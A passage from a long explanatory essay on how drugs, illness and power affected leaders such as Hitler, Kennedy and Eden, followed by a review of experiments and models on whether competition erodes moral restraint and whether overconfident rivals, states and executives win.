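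The writer Norman Ohler argued in *Blitzed*, first published in German in 2015, that Hitler became dependent on Eukodal. Many of Morell's notes don't name what he injected, so the argument depends on how many of those injections one assumes were Eukodal. The historian Richard Evans argued in The Guardian in 2016 that Ohler greatly exaggerated drug use among ordinary Germans and came close to excusing them for supporting the regime. *Was Hitler Ill?*, by the doctor Hans-Joachim Neumann and the historian Henrik Eberle, examined the medical evidence and concluded that neither illness nor drugs explained Hitler's decisions.

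The order of events supports Neumann and Eberle. Hitler had invaded Poland and the Soviet Union, begun the murder of Europe's Jews and refused to let an encircled army retreat from Stalingrad before Morell gave him Eukodal in the summer of 1943. Ohler himself accepts that Hitler's aims came before the drugs. The drugs may still have helped him stay optimistic or keep working in the last two years of the war.

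### How much rivalry had to do with it

All three men were ill, in pain or exhausted when they took most of these drugs, so their use was mainly treatment rather than enhancement. The clearest exception is Kennedy's first visit to Jacobson, when he wanted more energy for his election campaign against Richard Nixon. Two friends who used Jacobson's injections had recommended them. There is no sign that Kennedy thought Nixon was taking anything.

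The same is true of the summit. Kennedy feared that Khrushchev would notice any weakness, so the rivalry made it more important for him to look fit. That pressure would have been just as strong if he had been certain that Khrushchev took nothing, so it isn't indirect pressure in the sense used for cyclists. A sick leader is more like the underdog in the earlier game, who has a reason to dope even against a clean rival. An agreement by both sides to stay clean would therefore have done little to help Kennedy, because he would still have been on crutches.

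Secrecy also limits how far drug use can spread between leaders. Cyclists doped partly because they believed everyone else did, but a leader who doesn't suspect a rival's injections feels no pressure from them.

None of the three seems to have taken a drug to become more ruthless. Eden and Hitler wanted relief from illness, and Kennedy wanted to move easily and have energy. If the drugs weakened any traits that restrained them, that was a side effect, so the leaders and the people around them were less likely to be watching for it.

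### Modafinil at the White House

More recent evidence concerns White House staff. The White House Medical Unit is a military unit that cares for the president and senior officials. In January 2024, the US Department of Defense (DoD) Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD Internal Controls Related to Patient Eligibility* found "severe and systemic problems" in how the unit handled medicines. The unit had given prescription drugs, including controlled substances, to staff who were not entitled to them, and had no qualified pharmacist overseeing it.

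Witnesses said that Provigil, a brand of modafinil, and Ambien, a sleeping pill, were easy to get at the White House clinic. One told investigators that medics could hand out both without a doctor present, according to Federal Times. The witness also said a doctor had asked them to find some Provigil for someone as "a parting gift for leaving the White House". Staff sometimes received specialist care under false names and dates of birth. The investigation began with a hotline call in 2018. Federal Times reports that, of the Washington clinics reviewed, only the White House was breaking the rules in this way.

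These findings are about staff, and don't show that any president took modafinil, nor how many staff took it or why. A wakefulness pill and a sleeping pill would suit people who work long hours and cross time zones, whether or not they were competing with anyone. A parting gift is even weaker evidence of pressure at work, since the person was about to leave. The findings do show that people near the top of a government could get these drugs with very few questions, so cost and difficulty would have done little to stop anyone who wanted an advantage.

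### Hubris syndrome

Owen also argues that power can change leaders without any drug. In 2009 he and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed a condition, *hubris syndrome*, that develops in people who have held substantial power for some time and usually fades once they lose it. Its 14 signs include excessive self-confidence, contempt for others, restless and impulsive action, and a belief that history will vindicate the leader. The diagnosis requires at least three signs, including at least one of the five that aren't in the standard lists of personality disorders. Owen and Davidson excluded anyone with a history of major depression.

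A diagnosis of hubris syndrome requires only three of 14 symptoms, so a prime minister who was very sure of himself, cared too much about his image and spoke of himself as "we" would qualify, even if he governed well. Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, proposes stricter criteria. A leader would have to become markedly more grandiose after gaining power, and also become more reckless, impulsive or irresponsible, or worse at planning.

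Freedman doubts that observers can judge such signs independently of results. Margaret Thatcher took an enormous gamble when she fought for the Falkland Islands in 1982, which looks bold because Britain won but would probably look reckless if Britain had lost. He adds that hubris is only one way to fail. The Shah of Iran, secretly dying of cancer, wavered in 1978 between opening up his country's politics and crushing the protests, and did neither. Other critics think the behaviour of powerful people is a political problem and should not be treated as an illness.

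Researchers have looked for more objective signs of hubris syndrome in leaders' speech. They have found that leaders thought to have the syndrome use "we", "us" and "our" more often relative to "I", "me" and "my". In *The Hungarian hubris syndrome*, Magyari, Pléh and Forgács (2022) tried to identify affected prime ministers in Hungary from their speech. But this sign is only as reliable as the original judgment about which leaders were hubristic, and a prime minister may say "we" simply because he speaks for a government.

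That original judgment is hard to check. Two psychiatrists would normally interview the same patient and see whether they agreed, but Selten points out that leaders with hubris syndrome are very unlikely to cooperate. He suggests following successful young politicians and business people over time. This would also help separate the effect of power from selection, because very confident people are more likely to win power.

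Selten thinks doctors could tell hubris syndrome apart from the effects of amphetamines fairly easily. That may be true of a patient who agrees to a blood test, but a historian or colleague would struggle from a distance, because both can cause overconfidence and impaired judgment, and a leader who takes stimulants is likely to hide it. Hubris syndrome is an unlikely explanation for Eden or Kennedy in any case, because neither had been in office long. Eden had been prime minister for about 18 months when he agreed to the Suez plan, and Kennedy had been president for less than five months when he went to Vienna.

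Lord David Owen's proposed remedy was to limit British prime ministers to ten years in office, or eight if parliaments became shorter, according to his website. Selten wants a worldwide limit of eight years. Such limits might help with hubris, but they would not have affected Eden or Kennedy.

### Secrecy and the people who could intervene

Kennedy's other doctors tried to stop the injections. In November 1961 Eugene Cohen, who treated his Addison's disease, warned him in a letter that such drugs were not for someone who might have to decide the fate of the world in a split second. Kraus objected too. But they could only appeal to Kennedy, and by Jacobson's account, Kennedy laughed and tore up Jacobson's letter of resignation. The arrangement was secret even inside the White House. When Kennedy wanted Jacobson, a staff member left a message at Jacobson's office from "Mrs. Dunn".

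Freedman argues that democracies have better ways than dictatorships of dealing with a leader who becomes unfit. Thatcher's ministers, for instance, forced her out in 1990 after she became increasingly overbearing. They could do this because they saw how she behaved, whereas hardly anyone in Kennedy's government could have known what Jacobson was injecting. The Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1967, lets the vice-president and a majority of the Cabinet declare a president unable to serve, but they too can act only on what they know. Leaders who want secrecy can also get worse care because they avoid the best specialists.

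The Suez crisis suggests that governments can manage without an exhausted leader. In November 1956 Eden went to Jamaica for three weeks to recover. While he was away, the Cabinet arranged the withdrawal of troops from Egypt, negotiated American support for the pound and calmed angry Conservative MPs, according to Smith's article *In sickness and in power* (2020). Ministers could probably have taken over some of his work a month earlier, when he was sick and sleeping badly. But Britain had no clear constitutional procedure for choosing a stand-in, either when R. A. Butler stood in for Eden or when Dominic Raab stood in for Boris Johnson, who fell ill with Covid-19 in 2020.

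## Experiments on whether competition wears down moral restraint

Hubris syndrome is supposed to change leaders without any drug, but researchers cannot test this by assigning high office at random. Economists have run smaller experiments on the related question of whether competition alone makes people more willing to harm others for money. Participants have to give up a payment to spare an animal or help a stranger, so these experiments test something closer to empathy than to hesitation or risk aversion.

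### Money or a mouse

In May 2012 Armin Falk and Nora Szech ran the best-known of these experiments with 787 people in Bonn, and they published the results in Science a year later. According to the economics website Econlib, the instructions told participants that a healthy young mouse with about two years to live was in their care. They could take extra money and have the mouse gassed, or refuse the money and let it live. A 30-second video showed the gassing. Laboratories had already scheduled the mice to die, so anyone who refused the money saved one.

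Some participants decided alone, once, whether to take €10 and let a mouse die. Others were paired as a "buyer" and a "seller" and had three minutes to agree on how to split €20. If they agreed, the mouse died. In a larger market, seven buyers and nine sellers made each other offers under the same rules. The pairs and the larger markets played ten rounds, and one randomly chosen round counted.

| Setting | Share willing to let the mouse die for €10 or less |
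|---|---|
| Alone, one decision | 46.0% |
| Pair, ten rounds | 72.2% |
| Seven buyers and nine sellers, ten rounds | 75.9% |

Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. They thought this happened because traders shared the guilt, saw others trading and so found it more acceptable, and were distracted from the mouse by thinking about money. In the University of Bonn's press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Szech said that markets made little difference when people traded goods with no moral significance. The results therefore don't simply reflect a general tendency to accept less money in a market.

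Most of the increase came before there was much rivalry. A lone buyer and seller need each other, whereas nine sellers facing seven buyers know that at least two sellers will be left without a deal. Adding these rivals raised the share by less than four percentage points.

### Was it the market?

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that Falk and Szech's results showed people having more scruples in the market than outside it, the opposite of what Falk and Szech claimed. In most markets, shoppers take or leave a fixed price, as when deciding whether to pay extra for fair-trade chocolate. The participants who decided alone were in that position, while the pairs bargained, which is more typical of wage talks or negotiations between governments. The dispute is partly about what to call a market, and it matters less for rival firms and states, which bargain.

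Breyer and Weimann also counted dead mice instead of willing participants. About 46% of the mice died when people decided alone and 47.7% when pairs bargained, even though a pair can kill a mouse only if both people agree. Falk and Szech had calculated that if people's scruples were the same in both settings, both members of a pair would accept €10 only 0.459 × 0.459 = 21.1% of the time. Breyer and Weimann replied that a pair can make a deal even if one member would refuse €10. For example, someone who would settle for €4 can make a deal with someone who wants €15, because their demands add up to less than €20. If scruples were unchanged, more than 21.1% of the mice would therefore have died, but how many more depends on what each person would have demanded.

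Their strongest objection is that several things changed at once. The pairs bargained over the price, shared responsibility for the decision and played ten rounds instead of one. Any of these could have caused the difference.

### Repeated decisions

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of bargaining from that of repetition. Their participants in Zurich chose between money and a donation of 60 Swiss francs, which would pay for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. Pairs bargained over how to split 20 francs, and if they agreed, the patient lost the donation. In the version without bargaining, one member of each pair decided alone which splits to accept.

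Falk and Szech compared a single decision made alone with ten rounds of bargaining. Bartling and colleagues added the two missing combinations, a single round of bargaining and ten rounds of deciding alone. The table shows the share of people who would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining | 41.8% | 74.5% |

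The original comparison shows a rise from 41.2% to 74.5%, close to the rise in Bonn. But bargaining made almost no difference in a single round. Over ten rounds the difference was about five points, which could easily be chance. Repetition raised the share by 28 points or more, with or without bargaining.

Part of that rise comes from how the researchers counted. Like Falk and Szech, they classified people by the lowest amount they accepted in any of the ten rounds, so someone who gave in once counted as willing. If everyone had a 10% chance of giving in during any one round, independently of the other rounds, 65% would give in at least once. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median instead, the shares over ten rounds fell to about 57%, still well above 41%.

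Among the people who decided alone ten times, 41 of 98 asked for the same amount every time, and 41.5% of these were willing to accept 10 francs or less. The other 57 changed their demand at least once. Of these, 89.5% were willing to accept 10 francs or less in at least one round, but only 42.1% were willing in every round. Many seem to have relaxed their usual standard in some rounds. One possible reason is *moral licensing*, in which having behaved well makes people feel entitled to behave worse afterwards. Average willingness stayed about the same from round to round, so people don't seem to have gradually lost their scruples.

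With about 100 people in each group, the ten-round results cannot rule out a bargaining effect of up to about 17 points. Two people splitting a sum also have no competitors. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, tested markets of five buyers and five sellers in Amsterdam, where each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccines. They compared traders with people who made similar choices alone the same number of times. Over four rounds, 89% of traders cancelled a donation at least once for €1.50 or less, compared with 59% of those who decided alone. In the first round the figures were 62% and 49%, a difference that could be due to chance.

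Repetition therefore explains much of the original result, but perhaps not all of it. The findings from Zurich and Amsterdam may differ because weakening restraint takes several competitors rather than one bargaining partner.

### Forty-five tests of one question

These disagreements show how much a result can depend on the design of one experiment. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues therefore asked many research teams to each design an online experiment, with real money and no deception, in which one group of participants competed and another did not. The organisers received 95 designs, randomly chose 50 and ran the 45 that the teams delivered as working software. In January 2022 they randomly assigned 18,123 people to these experiments, about 400 to each.

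The experiments differed widely in design. In one, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, and those in the competition group earned a bonus for reporting more correct answers than a rival. Cheating was the measure of immorality. In another, 25 people competed for £10 by positioning sliders on a screen, then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity. In a third, participants received symbolic medals for their rank in a word-coding task and could then pay a small sum to raise or lower the earnings of others in their group.

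Overall, competition made behaviour slightly worse. When the organisers analysed every experiment in the same way, the pooled effect size was −0.086 (95% confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). The teams' own analyses gave −0.085. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. The gap between 46% and 72% in the mouse experiment is about half a standard deviation, or about six times the pooled effect.

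The effect of competition ranged from clearly harmful to clearly beneficial across designs. In the common analysis, seven of the 45 designs gave at least suggestive evidence that competition made behaviour worse, two that it made behaviour better, and 36 gave neither.

Some spread in the results is inevitable, because a sample of 400 people gives an imprecise estimate. If every design had measured the same true effect, about 95% of the results would have fallen within 0.21 of the average. The actual spread was much wider, and Huber and colleagues attribute about 73% of the variation to real differences between designs. They could rule out differences in participants or analysis as explanations because they had assigned people to the designs at random and analysed all the data in the same way. They estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about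 twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten.

Which features of a design matter is less clear. Huber and colleagues sorted the designs by the kind of moral behaviour, whether winners earned money, and whether behaving badly helped someone win. Together these features explained only about 6% of the real variation in results. The last feature seems especially relevant to doping, where athletes break the rules to get ahead, but the experiments gave no clear sign that it mattered. With only 45 designs, the analysis could have missed a moderate difference.

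The pooled effect may also be slightly too large. In four designs, dropout rates differed between the competing and non-competing groups, and excluding those designs reduces the estimate to −0.066. But the participants were strangers competing online for small sums. A manager whose career depends on beating a colleague might react more strongly, but these data can't show whether that is true.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

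Economists call this argument the *replacement excuse*. It holds that the harm will happen whatever one person does, so that person may as well take the benefit. Unlike the pressure in the doping dilemma, it does not depend on fear of losing to a rival. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide losses at the American energy company Enron, said that if he had refused, the company would have found someone else.

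Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested the excuse that someone else will do it anyway, using groups of eight people and eight mice. Each person privately chose whether to take €10, and if even one took it, all eight mice died. Nobody competed, because each person's payment did not depend on what the others did. In total, 58.6% took the money, including at least one person in every group, so all the mice in those groups died. Among people who decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. This comparison group has the same size and result as the one in the 2013 experiment, so it is probably the same 124 people.

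Suppose someone would pay €30 to save the eight mice. If her refusal would certainly save them, she should turn down €10. If she thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the other seven will all refuse, her refusal is worth €7.50 on average, and she should take the money. In general, a person who cares only about consequences takes the money when

m > p × c

where m is the money, p is the chance that everyone else refuses, and c is what saving the mice is worth to her.

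Falk and colleagues asked participants to estimate p, the chance that all seven others would refuse, and those who gave lower estimates were much more likely to take the money. Most of them still overestimated it. If each person refuses 41.4% of the time, as in this experiment, p is about 0.2%. At that chance, only someone who valued the mice at more than about €4,800 would have reason to refuse on consequences alone. Of the people who were certain that refusing would make no difference, 17.9% refused anyway, which suggests that a minority follow a rule against doing harm whatever others do.

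The excuse can become true, because people who expect others to take the money take it themselves. In a version with charity donations instead of mice, 58.3% of people in groups chose the money in the first round, and 70.8% chose it in the second, after learning that their group had lost its donation. Among people who decided alone, the share barely changed when they chose again.

Falk and colleagues also had groups choose one at a time, with each person told what the earlier ones had done. Only two of the 30 groups kept their donation. In the first round, about 95% of people who chose after someone had destroyed the donation took the money, compared with about 32% of those who chose while it was intact. This is the most direct evidence that people are more likely to take the money when they know the harm will happen anyway.

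The excuse may be weaker when people clearly regard the act as wrong. In the 2017 working paper *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, Bartling and Özdemir reported that people did not use the excuse when a social norm condemned the selfish choice, but were more inclined to use it when no norm existed. In the published version (2023), they claimed only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse.

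The Amsterdam experiments suggest that a norm against harmful trades may not be enough to prevent them. Ziegler and colleagues compared markets in which each person could make at most three trades with markets in which any trader could supply everyone. Refusing to trade prevented some harm in the restricted markets, but in the unrestricted ones someone else could always make the trade instead. The last trades gave a buyer and a seller only €0.20 to share, and each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation. In the unrestricted markets, 83% of people tried to make trades with such small gains, compared with 32% in the restricted ones, even though participants considered trading about equally inappropriate in both.

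To test whether beliefs about others caused the extra trading, the researchers told some traders about an earlier session in which many people had traded, and others about one in which few had. Those who expected more trading by others traded more themselves.

### Behaviour, values and selection

The claim that competition wears down morals can mean that people behave worse while competing, that they come to care less about right and wrong, or that selection favours less scrupulous people. People can behave worse without caring less about right and wrong, because they can accept money for doing something they still believe is wrong.

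Nearly all of this evidence is about behaviour. It supports a small average effect of competition, which varies with the situation, and a larger effect when people know that someone else would do the harm anyway. Ziegler and colleagues cite evidence from outside the laboratory that countries competing to register ships have relaxed their rules, but this does not show whether any official's conscience changed.

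To find out whether values change, researchers need to ask people what they think is right, or measure their choices again once the competition is over. Falk and Szech did neither, so their conclusion about moral values went beyond their data. Ziegler and colleagues did both. Participants thought trading was slightly more acceptable in markets than when deciding alone, but the market's rules hardly affected these views, even though they greatly affected behaviour. The amounts people would accept to cancel donations before and after the main part of the experiment had a correlation of 0.90, so those who cared most at the start usually still cared most at the end, though the average could have shifted. The sessions lasted less than two hours, so they are weak evidence of how 20 years in a ruthless business affects someone.

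Random assignment gives every setting a similar mix of people, so the experiments mostly exclude selection. But people do differ in ways that selection could act on. Falk and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who let the mouse die tended to be less agreeable and more Machiavellian, meaning unemotional and detached from conventional morality. Deckers, Falk and colleagues also looked for traits that protect people against the effect of markets, and found only fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

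Ziegler and colleagues tested one kind of selection, in which a few people without scruples do all the harm while everyone else refuses. This could happen if any trader can supply the whole market. They formed some groups only from people whose concern for the donations was close to average. These groups traded just as much as the mixed ones, so the harm did not depend on unscrupulous individuals. But nobody in these markets could go bankrupt, lose a job or win promotion, so the experiments cannot show whether people who are overconfident or have fewer scruples are more likely to succeed in careers and elections.

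## Whether bold and overconfident rivals win

Shedding caution helps a competitor only if bold competitors do better than careful ones, which depends heavily on what happens when two bold competitors meet.

Suppose two equally strong rivals want a prize worth V = 10. If both are cautious, they share it and get 5 each. If only one is bold, the cautious one backs down and the bold one takes all 10. If both are bold, they fight. Each wins half the time, and the fight harms each by an amount k, so each can expect V/2 − k.

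With k = 2, two bold rivals expect 3 each. Each rival does better by being bold, whether the other is bold (3 instead of 0) or cautious (10 instead of 5). Both are therefore bold, and each ends up with less than the 5 they would get if both were cautious. The doping dilemma has the same structure.

With k = 8, two bold rivals who fight each get −3 on average, so it is better to back down from a bold opponent. It is still better to be bold against a cautious one. In a large population, bold people do well while they are rare and badly once they are common. The two types do equally well when the bold make up a share V/2k of the population, which is 0.625. A bold person then expects 0.625 × (−3) + 0.375 × 10 = 1.875, and a cautious person expects 0.375 × 5 = 1.875.

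A rival's boldness therefore encourages boldness when a fight would do little harm, and encourages giving way when a fight would do great harm. A cyclist who learns that a rival is doping has a reason to dope too. A government that learns its nuclear-armed neighbour will never back down has a reason to give way, and becoming equally reckless would only make a disaster more likely. But the government would benefit from getting a *reputation* for recklessness before its neighbour did, which puts it under pressure to appear reckless.

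### How overconfidence can pay

Unlike the rivals in that contest, overconfident people misjudge their odds. *Dead Certain* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2012) cites a 2011 model by Johnson and Fowler in which overconfident competitors, despite this, spread at the expense of accurate and underconfident ones under a wide range of conditions.

In the model, two rivals each know their own strength but see the other's imperfectly, and each claims the prize if they think they are the stronger. If only one claims it, that rival gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, the stronger wins, and the fight harms both. Overconfident rivals add a fixed amount to their own strength when comparing. Strategies that gain more become more common.

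A simple version shows when the mistake pays. Suppose each rival misjudges the other's strength by one point, too high or too low with equal chances. Among accurate people, a little extra confidence changes a woman's decision in only two situations:

- She is almost one point stronger than her rival but overestimates him, so she would wrongly have stayed out. Now she claims the prize and always gets it. Her rival fights her only when he underestimates her, which is half the time, so she gains V − k/2 on average.
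- She is just over one point weaker but underestimates her rival, so she would rightly have stayed out by a narrow margin. Now she claims the prize, her rival always fights, and she loses k.

The two situations are equally common, so extra confidence pays if V − k/2 is greater than k, or

V > 1.5k

With a prize of 10 and a cost of 2, she gains 9 in one situation and loses 2 in the other. If the cost rises to 8, she gains 6 in the first and loses 8 in the second. The gain and the loss are equal at a cost of about 6.7.

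The benefit of overconfidence stops growing once people overrate themselves by one point, the same amount by which they misjudge each other. Beyond that, more confidence only leads them into more fights with stronger opponents. The model therefore predicts the most overconfidence where rivals find it hardest to judge each other's strength.

### Fifty simulated states

*Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) tested overconfidence among many rivals at once by simulating a map of 900 provinces divided among 50 states. In each round, a state collected resources from its provinces and looked for the neighbour it had the best chance of beating. It attacked if it thought that chance was better than even. The side that committed more resources was more likely to win, and the winner took a province.

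Each state multiplied its own resources by a fixed confidence factor when it decided whether to attack. A state with a factor of 1 judged itself correctly, and a state with a factor of 4 was willing to attack a neighbour almost four times as strong as itself. The factor had no effect on who won the fight. Neighbours saw a state's true strength, so no state could win by bluffing.

The typical state began with accurate beliefs, but over 200 runs the typical survivor was clearly overconfident, with an overconfidence factor of around 4 in one run that the researchers describe in detail. Extremely overconfident states did badly. Moderately overconfident states did well partly because they often joined in when a weak neighbour was already fighting someone else. They also fought more wars, which the researchers compare to buying more lottery tickets.

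As in a lottery, the winners' success can hide how bold states do on average. Suppose 16 bold states each fight four wars at even odds, doubling in size with each win and disappearing if they lose. On average, one state wins all four wars and grows to 16 times its original size, while the other 15 disappear. The combined size of the group is unchanged, so boldness brought no overall gain. Yet the largest state is bold, and someone who studied only large states would conclude that boldness works. A ruler who chose boldness at the start would face about a 94% chance of ruin.

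The simulated states also could not respond to overconfident neighbours by becoming more careful after a defeat or by forming defensive alliances, as real states might. The researchers accept that such alliances would protect weak states and reduce the advantage of overconfidence.

Bold states have a mixed record in war. According to Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, countries that started wars have lost between a quarter and a half of them since 1500, and most of them since 1945. But these figures leave out every case in which the threatened country gave in without a war. In the models, much of the advantage of boldness comes from prizes won without a fight, so the record of wars alone understates that advantage. The researchers also say that overconfidence may no longer bring benefits.

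### Whether accurate risk-takers would do as well

The accurate competitors in these models follow a poor rule. They claim a prize only if they think they are more likely to win than lose, regardless of the prize's value or the cost of fighting. If the prize is worth 10 and a fight costs 2, fighting is worthwhile whenever the chance of winning is above 20%. Someone who correctly estimates her chance at 30% should fight, because she can expect to gain 1, but under this rule she doesn't. An overconfident person with the same chance might believe it is 60% and therefore fight.

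Accurate beliefs become an advantage when the cost changes. If a fight costs 8, it is worth entering only when the chance of winning is above 80%. The accurate person stays out, but the overconfident one fights because she still thinks she is likely to win. A willingness to take good gambles can therefore bring the benefits of overconfidence without the mistakes. In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues criticise explanations of this kind for neglecting the difference between biased beliefs and biased actions. A false belief can be useful if it leads to the best action, but a biased action is by definition a loss.

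One of the simulation's results supports this criticism. When Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman let states attack at worse than even odds, underconfident states did best. Overconfident states did even better than before when states required better than even odds to attack. Overconfidence therefore seems to help mainly by correcting a rule that makes states too cautious about attacking.

The researchers reply that overrating oneself by a fixed amount is quick and simple, whereas weighing every risk correctly takes a lot of information. That may explain why people evolved to be overconfident, but it is a weaker reason for a government with an intelligence service and weeks to decide to be overconfident.

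Overconfident people benefit when others give up prizes too easily, but their rivals can adapt. A rival who works out that fighting is worthwhile when the chance of winning is above 20% will give up far fewer prizes. If everyone worked this out, an overconfident person would have to fight more often and would win less.

### War games with people

Experiments on people have mostly tested whether confident people attack more, and provide less evidence on whether they win. In experiments that Johnson, McDermott and colleagues published in 2006, people connected by a computer network played political leaders in a dispute. Men were overconfident about their chances, but women were not. The more overconfident players were also more likely to attack.

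McDermott, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Testosterone and Aggression in a Simulated Crisis Game*, studied 186 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Men were much more likely than women to act aggressively, and they were also more likely to lose their fights. This suggests that boldness can backfire, but the study compared men with women, not confident players with cautious ones. Its results are also probably not independent of the earlier experiment's, because many of the same researchers ran both and the players may be the same people. Losing more fights also doesn't always mean finishing behind. If a victory gains a lot and a defeat loses little, a player who wins four fights out of ten may gain more than a player who wins two out of three.

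Narcissism may matter too. *Finger length ratio (2D : 4D) and sex differences in aggression* (2007) reports that in a simulated war game, highly narcissistic men had more than ten times the odds of launching an unprovoked attack. For example, if 10% of less narcissistic men attacked, ten times the odds would mean about 53% of highly narcissistic men did.

In the 2012 experiment, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues asked 130 men, mostly students at a Californian university, to respond as US president to three invented crises: an airliner hijacking, a Taliban resurgence in Afghanistan and a possible coup against a socialist leader in Latin America. Each man chose between giving ground, negotiating and using force, then rated from 0 to 10 how likely his choice was to succeed. The more confident men chose more aggressive policies.

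The crises had no right answers, so the experiment could not show whether the confident men were overconfident or whether their policies would have worked. The men also rated their confidence after choosing. Some may have chosen force because they were confident, while others may have expected any use of force to achieve more than talks. The researchers also cite an older finding by Etheredge that senior US State Department officials who were more domineering toward subordinates and family members were more likely to endorse threatening or using force in 49 past crises.

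### Advisers who compete for clients

Leaders rarely judge their chances alone, and their advisers may be competing for influence. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* reports experiments in which people sold advice. Advisers expressed too much confidence, which helped them sell. They were overconfident even when each was paired with a single customer, and more so when they competed with other sellers.

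Suppose two advisers are each right 70% of the time. One says she is 70% sure and the other says he is 90% sure. A client who cannot check their records will probably choose him, so the honest adviser has a reason to claim 90% too. Once both do, each again has an even chance of being hired, but the client no longer learns how reliable they are. The overconfidence here mainly hurts the client, so the advisers have little reason to stop.

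An adviser only has to sound certain, which doesn't require changing what they believe. But Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman cite the biologist Robert Trivers's argument that people who sincerely overrate themselves are more convincing because they have no doubts to hide. An adviser who had to persuade experienced clients might therefore do better to lose their doubts. A leader who picks the surest adviser may then become overconfident too, even while reasoning sensibly from the advice.

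### Winning promotion and performing well

Studying companies lets researchers compare how bold people reach the top with what they do there. Chief executives' estimates of their own chances are hard to collect and check, so researchers often infer overconfidence from how executives handle their own money. Economists such as Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate have looked at share options, which let an executive buy the company's shares at a fixed price. An executive who can buy a £30 share for £10 could make £20 now. Taking that profit is usually prudent, because the executive's salary and reputation already depend on the company. Executives who keep waiting may be overrating the company's prospects.

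They may also know good news that outsiders don't, or enjoy risk. A measure based on options therefore can't easily separate overconfidence from a willingness to gamble, which are also the competing explanations in the models of conflict.

The evidence on whether overconfidence helps managers is mixed. Overconfident chief executives often pay too much for the companies they buy and pursue mergers that reduce their own firms' value. But in a presentation, Banerjee, Dai and colleagues cite research by Galasso and Simcoe and by others showing that overconfidence can encourage managers to invest in innovation. They add that optimistic managers may work harder to meet their own forecasts.

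The difference may come from the type of decision. If three bidders value a company at 90, 100 and 110 million and the true value is 100 million, the most optimistic one wins and overpays. This kind of auction selects the bidder who overestimates the most. An executive deciding whether to fund an uncertain invention is not bidding against anyone, and the usual mistake may be too much caution.

Promotion can select for overconfidence in much the same way. Suppose 20 equally able managers are competing to become chief executive. Ten are cautious and run safe projects that always earn 5. Ten underestimate risk and run projects that have a 30% chance of earning 12 and otherwise earn nothing, an average of 3.6. The chance that at least one risky project succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If the company promotes whoever earned the most, it will almost certainly promote an overconfident manager,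 even though such managers earn it less on average.

Goel and Thakor (2008), in *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance*, model such a contest and conclude that even a board acting in shareholders' interests would be more likely to promote an overconfident manager than a rational one, and would do so deliberately. This is because chief executives tend to be too cautious for shareholders, who can spread their money over many companies. Suppose a project will either gain or lose 10, so it is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above 50%, but a cautious executive insists on 70%. If he overestimates every chance by 20 points, he makes the right choices, but if he overestimates by 40, he accepts projects with only a 30% chance of success, which lose 4 on average.

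In Goel and Thakor's model, moderate overconfidence raises a company's value and extreme overconfidence lowers it, a pattern similar to that of the simulated states. Goel and Thakor also show that overconfident executives spend too little on gathering information. Their model predicts that boards will fire executives who are far too confident or far too timid.

Other evidence suggests that boards sometimes promote overconfident people by mistake. *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020) reports that overconfident executives were more likely to become chief executive at companies with busy or entrenched boards. Such boards may mistake a lucky gamble for skill. If boards chose overconfident executives purely for the benefits of overconfidence, distracted boards probably wouldn't choose them more often.

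Boards also change their preferences after a failure. According to *Who shall succeed*, boards replacing a chief executive who retires normally tend to choose someone with a similar level of confidence. After firing one, they tend to choose a successor with accurate beliefs, whatever the previous executive was like. Selection for boldness may therefore weaken after it has done obvious harm.

Overconfidence can also help people win promotion by making them work harder. In the model from *Overconfidence and gender gaps in career outcomes*, overconfident workers win more promotions and higher wages, but those promoted have lower expected ability than others at the same level. Their extra effort also builds their skills, so this ability gap may partly close over time. Their rivals may become discouraged and try less, which helps the overconfident worker but not the employer.

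The proportion of overconfident chief executives is higher in innovative industries, according to *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection*. They may perform better there, or innovative companies may produce more lucky gambles for boards to reward, and the proportion alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Leaders who start wars

In *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, Horowitz and Stam (2012) collected the military backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state between 1875 and 2004. They tested whether leaders' earlier experiences predicted who would start wars and lesser military disputes, but did not measure confidence or risk tolerance directly.

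Horowitz and Stam found that leaders who had served in the armed forces but never seen combat were significantly more likely to start disputes and wars than those who had fought. They suggest that such leaders, including Kaiser Wilhelm II and George W. Bush, feel familiar with military force without knowing its risks. *Self-confidence, Overconfidence and Prenatal Testosterone Exposure* reports a similar laboratory result, in which people with more experience of a task were less overconfident about it. But other studies that Horowitz and Stam cite, including one of villagers in Burundi, found that combat made people more willing to take risks, so combat may make leaders better informed without making them more timid.

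Former rebels were even more likely to start disputes. Rebellions usually fail and often end badly, so people who lead them are probably unusually tolerant of risk. A former rebel who becomes president has also survived a gamble that killed or ruined many others, as in the example of the 16 bold states, and may wrongly conclude that such gambles usually pay off.

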